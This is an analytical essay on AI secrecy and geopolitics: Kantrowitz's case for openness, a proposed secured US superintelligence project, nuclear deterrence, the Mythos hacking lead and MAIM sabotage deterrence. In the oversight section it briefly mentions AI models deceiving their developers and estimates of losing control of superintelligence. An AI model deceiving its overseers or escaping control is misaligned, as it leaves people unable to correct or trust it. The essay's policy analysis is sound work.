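### Kantrowitz's case for openness

Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that the costs of secrecy grow over time until a secretive state falls behind an open one. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published the essay. After Kantrowitz died, Peterson wrote in *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor* that the essay still guided the institute's work.

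The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called secrecy the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz accepted that openness helps adversaries, but claimed that it helps the open country more. He was writing about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and had no objection to hiding the positions of submarines. His argument runs as follows:

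1. Large technical advances depend on trying unexpected ideas and removing errors. Small improvements depend on this much less, because engineers can plan them.
2. Secrecy makes it harder for unexpected ideas to get a hearing. An inventor usually has to win support outside an organization before its leaders will listen, and a secret project cuts the inventor off from outsiders.
3. Secrecy protects "cherished errors", which are mistakes that powerful people don't want anyone to correct because their prestige, politics or money depends on them. In open science, critics attack such errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the side with more political power tends to win.
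4. Officials learn to use secrecy to hide waste, beat rival agencies and advance their careers. Others see that this works and is safe, and copy it.
5. These habits take time to spread. Secrecy can therefore work well in an emergency, when a new organization recruits people who still follow the norms of open science.
6. If secrecy outlasts the emergency, the organization decays, and open societies overtake the ones that rely on it.

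For step 4, Kantrowitz pointed to a 1982 order in which President Reagan forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. He read the forbidden motives as a summary of how secrecy corrupts.

Kantrowitz's best example came from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because he feared they would alert other countries to weaknesses in those countries' own codes, or invent codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that if a few academics could find what foreign governments' secret programs had missed, they could probably also find what the NSA had missed. He wanted the government to keep its secret programs but also fund small open ones that had no access to the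 secrets.

His evidence for step 6 was weaker. He observed that technology had developed fastest in Western Europe and America, where openness was greatest. But those countries also had large markets and a lot of capital, so the observation doesn't show how much openness contributed.

### Secret agencies that stayed effective

The Manhattan Project is an obvious counterexample, since it built a bomb in about three years under heavy secrecy. But it fits step 5, because it was a new organization that recruited many university scientists for a war. A fairer test is whether an institution can succeed at secret research for decades.

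Some secretive organizations have stayed capable for decades. In *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an online commentary and debate, one participant points out that the NSA and the big defense contractors did not get obviously worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Lockheed's secretive design shop was about 30 years old when it started work on stealth aircraft.

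Private companies also develop most of their products in secret, and secrecy doesn't seem to ruin them. Kantrowitz worried about work that neither the public nor a free market could check, which partly explains the difference. A company learns that its product is bad when customers stop buying it. AI labs hide many of their methods but sell the results, so customers and competitors test their claims every day. A national project that sold nothing would not have its claims tested this way.

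*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* narrows the disagreement to whether the harm from secrecy keeps growing or stays roughly constant. If it stays constant, a state can tolerate it for as long as the benefits of the secret outweigh it. Nobody has separated the effect of secrecy on old agencies from the effects of their budgets, so neither side can prove its case. The NSA and Lockheed are evidence against the claim that secrecy inevitably makes organizations decay. The narrower claim that secrecy protects bad technical decisions is more plausible, and such decisions can do damage within months.

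A short AI project might fall under Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies, but the government might not know when to end the secrecy. According to the commentary, the benefits of secrecy come early and are easy to see, while the harm builds up slowly and is hard for insiders to notice.

### A proposal for a secured national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes what the United States would need in order to build superintelligence without letting China steal or sabotage it. Harris and Harris, from the company Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special-forces operators.

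| Measure | Cost that the authors or their interviewees expect |
|---|---|
| New data centers at remote sites, with parts from trusted suppliers | Often more than a year of construction, and years to move supply chains out of China |
| Research offices far from cities | Some researchers would refuse to move |
| Checks on employees' families and travel, monitoring of their messages, and reviews of their personal phones and laptops | Slower research and frustrated staff |
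| Clearances for everyone on the project | Loss of some of the most capable people |
| Operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects | Risk of escalation |

One security expert estimated that reaching SL4, the RAND level meant to stop a leading state's standard operations, would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment." By that estimate, a lab that began in April 2025, when the proposal appeared, would finish in October 2026 at the earliest. The expert thought that SL5, the next level up, would almost certainly require entirely new data centers.

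Harris and Harris expected the project to cost significantly more each year than the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. That sum was almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They therefore wanted private investors to keep funding the project in return for profits from any models it could safely sell. The more the project keeps secret, the less it can sell and the more taxpayers have to provide.

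Some protection would be cheap. Former special-forces operators described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars and would not hinder researchers. The burdensome measures are mostly those that restrict what people can say, where they can work and whom the project can hire.

Most of these figures are the opinions of anonymous interviewees, and the published report blacks out many passages, so outsiders can't check them. American models have stayed months ahead of Chinese ones despite weak security, so the burden of secrecy should be weighed against the value of extending that lead by a few months. The report instead says the United States has no lead to lose until its labs are secure. If that were true, almost any burden would be justified.

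### How much the labs depend on foreign-born staff

A senior researcher at a leading American lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born, and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate. The AI Frontiers count of top researchers from China also suggests heavy dependence on Chinese researchers, but it covers the whole world rather than just American labs.

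Nobody knows how many of these people a secured project would lose. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would accept remote sites and surveillance because they regard the work as a calling. They may be right, but some willing researchers could still fail the vetting. They propose expanding a program that lets American national laboratories give foreign staff limited access, and using private background checks instead of slow government clearances. Anyone the project turned away would still know what they had learned, as Qian did.

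The burden of vetting would also fall hardest on the people whom China threatens. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese intelligence puts pressure on ethnic Chinese researchers, including some American citizens, by threatening their relatives in China. In 2022 the US Justice Department wound down its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and a senior official said the campaign had helped create a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Donovan reports that the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists over foreign interference and that 119 of them, almost half, lost their jobs. Their offenses were undisclosed affiliations, patents or grants.

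### Who checks a secret project?

A secret project has fewer people who can check whether a model is safe, or whether it does what its makers claim. Harris and Harris, who favor secrecy, take this problem seriously. Researchers who study how to control AI systems typically gave them estimates of 10% to 80% for the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Many lab insiders also doubted that their leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving them. A leader could easily become attached to a mistaken belief that a model is safe, and in a secret project few outsiders could challenge it.

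The proposal tries to replace outside critics with internal ones. An expert on AI control would report directly to the project's leadership, and several leaders would have to approve dangerous training runs. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and overseers would talk to researchers without going through managers. These measures are sensible but untested on a project of this kind. Harris and Harris concede that security requires a small group at the top, which could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

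The government would also have to stop people outside the project from publishing the same knowledge. It can already do this with patent applications under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, by issuing secrecy orders that last one year at a time and that the inventor can appeal. Gross reports that the patent office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. In 2012 the office asked for comments on extending the orders to economically important inventions. Business and legal groups replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system.

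AI researchers usually share their methods in papers and code, which patent rules don't cover. To keep a method secret after outsiders rediscovered it, the government would need something like a born-secret doctrine for AI methods. No appeals court ruled in the *Progressive* case, so it is uncertain whether the courts would allow this.

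## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

A state that keeps its AI knowledge secret gains a decisive advantage only if it can turn that knowledge into something that makes its rivals give way. That takes at least four steps, and any of them could fail.

| Step | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From secret knowledge to a better model | The holder trains a model that no rival can match. | The holder lacks chips, or the method stops working at large scale. |
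| From a better model to faster research | The model does enough of the work to speed up research as a whole. | Slow experiments or a shortage of compute hold the rest of the work back. |
| From research to weapons or wealth | Factories build the new designs, and soldiers or companies learn to use them. | Building, testing and training take years. |
| From weapons or wealth to a political result | The rival gives up something it cares about. | The rival can still retaliate, or cares more about the issue than the holder does. |

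If the holder had an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones, it would have only a 41% chance of completing all four. Nobody knows the real odds, and they probably differ a lot from step to step.

A lead can survive a slow step, because a rival on the same path faces the same delay. If both states need three years to turn a design into a weapon, the one that is eight months ahead in design will also deploy the weapon eight months earlier. But those three years give the rival time to prepare. It can hide its missiles or disconnect its military networks long before it has an equivalent weapon.

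### The case that a few months could be enough

Most military technologies give their owner only a limited edge, because a country that falls behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence is different because it would speed up progress in every military technology at once. It would also speed up production. He thinks that once robots can run factories that build more robots, the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year and outproduce any rival.

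The argument that a short lead could be decisive depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's systems become good enough to make that research ten times as fast. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The follower is still only six months behind in time, but the gap between their systems has grown from six months of ordinary progress to five years.

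Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be decisive on their own if they can hack well enough to shut down a rival's armed forces. The leading state would then not need to build new factories first, which is the slowest step in turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also discuss a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), summarizes their argument that other states could not accept the threat of one state becoming dominant or losing control of its AI.

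Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, detection science would already be 50 years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retired. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why a general speedup in research could threaten even weapons that seem safe today.

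### Does a lead grow by itself?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance would bring dominance. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. If so, the size of the gap between two states matters more than which of them reaches a particular level first.

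They give reasons to expect the gap to stay small. Each further improvement may take more compute and data than the last, while a follower can copy what the leader has already done. They concede that better algorithms could avoid this growing need for compute and data, particularly if each generation of AI finds more efficient ways to train the next. But those gains might also shrink over time.

The gap also depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. Suppose 30% of research time goes to training runs and experiments that AI cannot speed up, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. Research then takes 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes only 2.7 times as fast. A six-month lead would be worth about 16 months of ordinary progress, instead of the five years it would be worth if AI made all the research ten times as fast. The 30% is an invented figure, but the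 result depends heavily on the real one, which a lab with more compute could probably lower by running more experiments at once.

There is good evidence that AI systems can do long technical tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, data from the research nonprofit METR imply that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic's model found without human input shows that AI can also make important discoveries.

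The evidence that AI progress is speeding itself up is weaker. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. But more chips and money could also explain the acceleration. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new trend, and only six of its test tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

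Chinese models have not fallen further behind during this period, which is evidence against the claim that the leader's AI is already widening its lead. The weaker claim that progress compounds could still be true, since two countries on the same accelerating curve stay the same number of months apart.

Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will speed up science is getting stronger, but they say researchers have rarely measured the effect and have no sound way to project it. Some compounding seems likely, but a tenfold speedup is still a guess.

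### From an invention to a working weapon

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. He compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz reached a similar view by studying earlier weapons. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that a state's ability to adopt a major innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the armed forces have to reorganize to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using carriers more effectively.

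Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and great powers, argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity most benefits the country that spreads it through many industries, even if another country invented it. *Against racing to AGI* cites a paper in which Ding and Allan Dafoe consider it rather unlikely that states could turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI can help make them.

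In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon explains why putting an AI's ideas to military use takes time. Even if an AI system had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and keep information to themselves, and a smarter AI would not remove those conflicts.

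AI could shorten some of this work by designing production lines or training soldiers in simulations. If Aschenbrenner is right about robot factories, AI could eventually shorten nearly all of it. A lead in AI would turn into power fastest through hacking, because hacking needs no factories.

Even so, the state with the lead may not be the fastest at building what it invents. Aschenbrenner himself points out that China has built roughly as much new electricity capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total. A country that invents something eight months later but builds it a year faster would field it first.

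### Could the rival still retaliate?

Russia and China have a second-strike capability, meaning they could survive an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with an AI lead would have to overcome this capability before its lead could be decisive against either of them.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares most can outbid a richer and stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the United States has not been able to force it to give up its nuclear weapons. A huge AI-driven economic boom would not obviously change that.

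To escape the auction, the holder would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or disable the system that orders their use.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy and Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss whether AI could help an attacker find nuclear-armed submarines. The attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and by steering underwater drones. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single survivor could retaliate with as many as 200 warheads.

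Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine. In clear weather, lasers on satellites could detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. A navy could respond with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon relays a simpler suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where an enemy's submarine hunters cannot follow.

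**Mobile missiles.** Launchers that move by road look more vulnerable. AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them in satellite images, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. But the countermeasures are cheap. A country can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. AI can help with these measures too. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may improve deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine."

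**Missile defense.** Stopping a missile has usually cost more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a country spends $10 million on an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He writes that defense would cost less than attack if interceptors cost $100,000.

His numbers don't quite support this. Cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make it as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up 49% to 69% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Production costs would have to drop by another two-thirds or more to reach tenfold. They might fall that far, because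 the price of many parts also includes a lot of engineering and testing, but his figures don't show that they would.

A rival could also avoid the interceptors. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

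**Command systems.** Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hacking a credible way to disrupt retaliation. Some leaders have bunkers 700 meters underground, but they still need networks to send orders. A successful hack might only delay those orders, but that could give the attacker time to destroy more launchers.

The attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking a war. Some states also have backup plans. British submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Fearon adds that a worried state can disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly and use printed tables of random codes.

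### Why a 95 percent effective strike may not be enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a first strike could destroy 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal and still be a disaster for the attacker. Outside analysts estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads. If 5% survived, China would have 30 left. Even a few of those could destroy several American cities, a loss few leaders would accept in return for victory.

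Destroying every weapon is much harder than destroying most of them. Suppose an attacker has to hit 200 launchers and has a 99% chance of hitting each one. Its chance of hitting all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have a 95% chance of complete success, it would need a 99.97% chance of hitting each launcher. These figures assume that misses are independent. If misses tend to happen together, for example because the enemy has found a way to fool the sensors, a perfect strike becomes more likely, but so does a strike that misses a large part of the arsenal.

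No one could test the whole plan in advance, either. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to fire hundreds of nuclear missiles based on that report.

Pimpale replies to the 95% argument by saying that missile defense could intercept the surviving warheads. If 30 warheads were left and the defense stopped 90% of those launched, about three would get through. That is still terrible, but a leader who already expected a war might see it differently from one deciding whether to start a war. Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles would let an attacker use much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and weakening the moral barrier to a first strike.

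He also argues that the leader might not have to attack, because rivals might give way if it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. But the threat's credibility depends on how well a strike would work, and a rival that expects 30 of its warheads to survive one has good reason not to give way. However, the rival cannot test its deterrent against the new technology either, so its leaders might lose confidence in weapons that would have worked.

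Speed is a more serious problem for defenders. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI advances faster than states can adapt, arsenals will at times be unusually vulnerable. He adds that rivals might not notice if the United States used AI to analyze intelligence it already collects. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors, by contrast, would be visible for years before they were ready. Better analysis and hacking are therefore the threats most likely to surprise a rival, and a short lead could produce them.

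Finally, a superintelligence might invent something that nobody has thought of. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect us and there is little left to discuss. He is right that an unlimited hypothetical is a poor basis for policy, but this doesn't make surprises less likely. He argues more convincingly that the defender has many options, most of which don't require equally advanced AI.

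Deterrence between large nuclear powers would therefore probably survive a lead of several months. It would be less secure against a lead of several years, especially if the leader had kept its progress quiet. Small arsenals are at greater risk, since 5% of 40 warheads is only two.

### What the lead in hacking was worth

Mythos Preview is the best recent example of an AI lead that outsiders could observe. In April 2026 it was well ahead of any publicly available model at hacking.

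About 50 organizations had access at first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA also had access, and that its British counterparts could use the model through AISI. But Axios also reported that CISA, the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, did not have it two weeks after the launch. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The United States had the technology, but its government was not organized to use it, which is the problem Danzig describes.

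Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the access program, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Fixing flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By May 22 people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. A typical serious flaw took two weeks to patch. Many more patches were probably on the way, but the model had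 clearly moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them.

In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it began offering a successor, Mythos 5, through security products that give customers a patch or a warning but no control over the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the restricted release gave defenders "a window of time."

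Much less is known about what the US government gained. The Financial Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* adds that it was unclear whether the agency had used the model in live operations. The NSA may have collected valuable intelligence that will stay secret for years, but no government is known to have made a concession because the United States had Mythos Preview.

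Anthropic's lead over other American companies was short. It had predicted that a competitor would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within about a month, AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in six of ten, so Anthropic kept some advantage. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available, though OpenAI put strict limits on what the public version would do.

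The American lead over China lasted longer. In July AISI found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, performed like American models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. Open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview arrived in September. Matching Claude Mythos 5 took about as long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, released in October, matched the one Anthropic had released in June.

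So the United States had about five months, which was long enough for companies to repair a lot of important software, though not nearly all of it. China also benefited, since anyone who updates Firefox gets the repairs.

This was a limited test of whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Mythos Preview was exceptional at one kind of task, and it was not a superintelligence. AISI's simulated companies also had no defenders, and the model started with access to their networks, so its scores don't measure how it would perform against a well-protected military system. A longer lead with a more capable model could have a much greater effect.

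### How large an advantage does the evidence support?

A useful advantage makes a state better at something it already does. A large one changes who would win a war or an economic contest. A decisive one lets the state impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Writers on AI often go from claiming a useful advantage to claiming a decisive one without acknowledging the shift.

Mozilla's repairs are enough to show that a lead in AI is already useful, and the NSA presumably keeps engineers from an AI company in its offices because they help.

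A lead in AI could plausibly give a state a large advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks the first state to use advanced AI well on the battlefield could win similar wars, either against countries without nuclear weapons or over land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also worries that if China were first, AI-guided missiles could help it disable American forces in the region early in an invasion of Taiwan. If one side could reliably break into the other's military networks while protecting its own, it might win a conventional war quickly.

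A lead in AI might not give a lasting advantage once both sides had the technology. Fearon guesses that AI would then help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. Technological superiority also doesn't guarantee that a state will achieve its political goals. The United States had far better technology than North Vietnam and the Taliban, but lost to both.

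The evidence does not show that a lead of the present size would be decisive. To dominate China or Russia, the leading state would need AI that sped up research several times over, the ability to turn the results into usable power before its rivals reacted, and a way around nuclear retaliation. All three are possible. The first is the most likely and would make the other two easier, but no state has yet achieved it by a measurable margin.

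Anthropic's claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enormously advantageous is therefore easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would bring complete dominance. The best early sign that Aschenbrenner was right would be a rapid fall in the doubling time of AI capabilities, say from four months to a few weeks, at a lab whose rivals were not also speeding up. A government that waited for proof of the later steps might not get it until a rival's submarines could already be detected.

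## How does each answer affect the other?

The chance that a state keeps an AI secret and the chance that the secret is decisive affect each other, so an analyst who puts them at 70% and 50% can't simply multiply them to get a 35% chance of both. A secret has to last only as long as the holder needs to turn it into power, so a technology that can be put to use quickly is easier to keep secret for long enough. But a more valuable secret attracts more spies, and the measures that keep them out slow down the holder's own engineers, who then need the secret to last longer.

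### A model with invented numbers

A small model gives a sense of how much these connections could matter. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers and four quantities:

- W is the number of months the holder needs for conversion, from having the knowledge to getting results with it.
- R is the number of months rivals need to rediscover the knowledge.
- r is the monthly rate of leaks. At r = 0.05, the chance of a leak in any one month is about 5%.
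- A is the number of months a rival needs to put a leak to use.

If R is less than W, rivals work out the knowledge for themselves before the holder has finished, and the chance that the lead lasts long enough is zero. Otherwise the only danger is a leak. A leak in the last A months comes too late for a rival to use, so the secret has to hold for W − A months. With a constant leak rate, the chance of getting through that time without a leak is

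exp(−r × max(0, W − A)).

If the holder needs less time than a rival would need to use a leak, the exponent is zero and the chance is 100%. The table shows four cases, all with A set at four months.

| Case | r | W | R | Chance that the lead lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Tighter security, slower conversion | 0.02 | 15 | 18 | 80% |
| The same tighter security, faster rivals | 0.02 | 15 | 14 | 0% |
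| Higher stakes, more spying | 0.10 | 12 | 18 | 45% |

Tighter security means the holder takes 15 months to finish instead of 12. It still helps if rivals need 18 months, but if they need only 14, they finish first. With looser security, the holder would have finished before them and kept its 67% chance.

A real government would not know R. Suppose it thinks that any figure from 10 to 22 months is equally likely. With the looser security, success requires that rivals need at least 12 months, which has a probability of 10/12, so the overall chance is 0.83 × 0.67, or 56%. With the tighter security, success requires that they need at least 15 months, which has a probability of 7/12, so the overall chance is 0.58 × 0.80, or 47%. A government that planned around the average of 16 months would choose the tighter security, even though it gives a lower overall chance of success.

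Faster conversion makes leaks matter less. If AI let the holder finish in five months, even a leak rate of 0.10 would leave it a 90% chance. But rivals have AI too, and if they could use a leak after one month instead of four, the chance would fall back to 67%.

R may also be shorter than 18 months, since China was perhaps four to ten months behind at the end of 2026, although unaided rediscovery could take longer than that gap. If R were ten months, no plan that needed a year of sole possession could succeed, however good the security.

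The model gives only the chance that the holder has enough time, not the chance that conversion then brings dominance. Multiplying the first by the chance of dominance given enough time would give the chance of both. The model treats the lead as lost the moment a rival rediscovers the knowledge, even though the rival still has to convert it, which makes the results too pessimistic about the holder's chances. It also leaves out sabotage, war and countermeasures, which makes the results too optimistic. It assumes a constant leak rate for simplicity, but real leaks can be partial, and a well-placed spy may deliver many secrets at once.

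### Why a bigger prize is harder to keep

The leak rate depends partly on how much effort rivals put into spying. RAND estimates that a leading state can spend a hundred times as much on a top-priority operation as on a standard one. A lab might block standard operations for years, then face a top-priority one once a rival decides that the lab's secrets could determine the balance of power.

The holder's own supporters can help persuade rivals of that. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and think such arguments give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. A government that wants public money for an expensive secret project has to explain why the project matters, and foreign intelligence services can read the explanation.

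Rivals can also attack a project instead of copying it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for deterrence between nuclear powers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state.
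2. The other major powers know this, so they watch for projects that are getting close.
3. If a project looks threatening enough, they disrupt it. They can begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, and attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.
4. Each state expects this response, so none makes an all-out bid for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They think AI projects are easy targets for now. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a developer can't easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for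 months or years.

If they are right, the holder could lose its advantage even if it kept every secret. Rivals that believed premise 2 would have a reason to attack, which would get stronger as the holder got closer to finishing.

Better security might raise the risk of a serious attack. A rival that can steal a model's weights can narrow the gap quietly, which is much safer than firing missiles. For that reason, one defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counted such theft as a kind of maiming attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways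 that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take the opposing view. They want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Rivals have less reason to attack if an attack would achieve little. Both views can be right at different times. Resilience may discourage attack once it is in place, but rivals who see it coming have a reason to attack before then.

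### Could rivals see a project in time and stop it?

MAIM requires each state to know roughly what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centers, but a new algorithm can matter as much and is much harder to spot. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though DeepSeek publishes its models. Arnold imagines that American analysts might mistake China's stockpiling of advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service for a rush to build superintelligence, or might miss a real breakthrough.

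Arnold also observes that high stakes lead states to hide more. If each side thinks superintelligence would bring dominance, both will tighten security and perhaps spread false information about their progress. The spying that MAIM needs would lead them to hide even more, because an agent who can monitor a lab's progress can usually steal its methods too.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a similar problem with the point at which rivals would act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this is too late, since such a system might reach a decisive capability before anyone reacted. The line is also hard to define, because AI takes over research gradually and a state could keep moving a little further without clearly crossing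 it. The original proposal would use the threat of attack to win inspection rights. Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections a rival can't see what it is threatening to punish, so its threat isn't credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to respond. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. They think poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least add warnings and inspections.

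That answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that poor visibility could push states toward early or mistaken attacks. A holder that hides its progress well can't count on rivals to assume it has made little.

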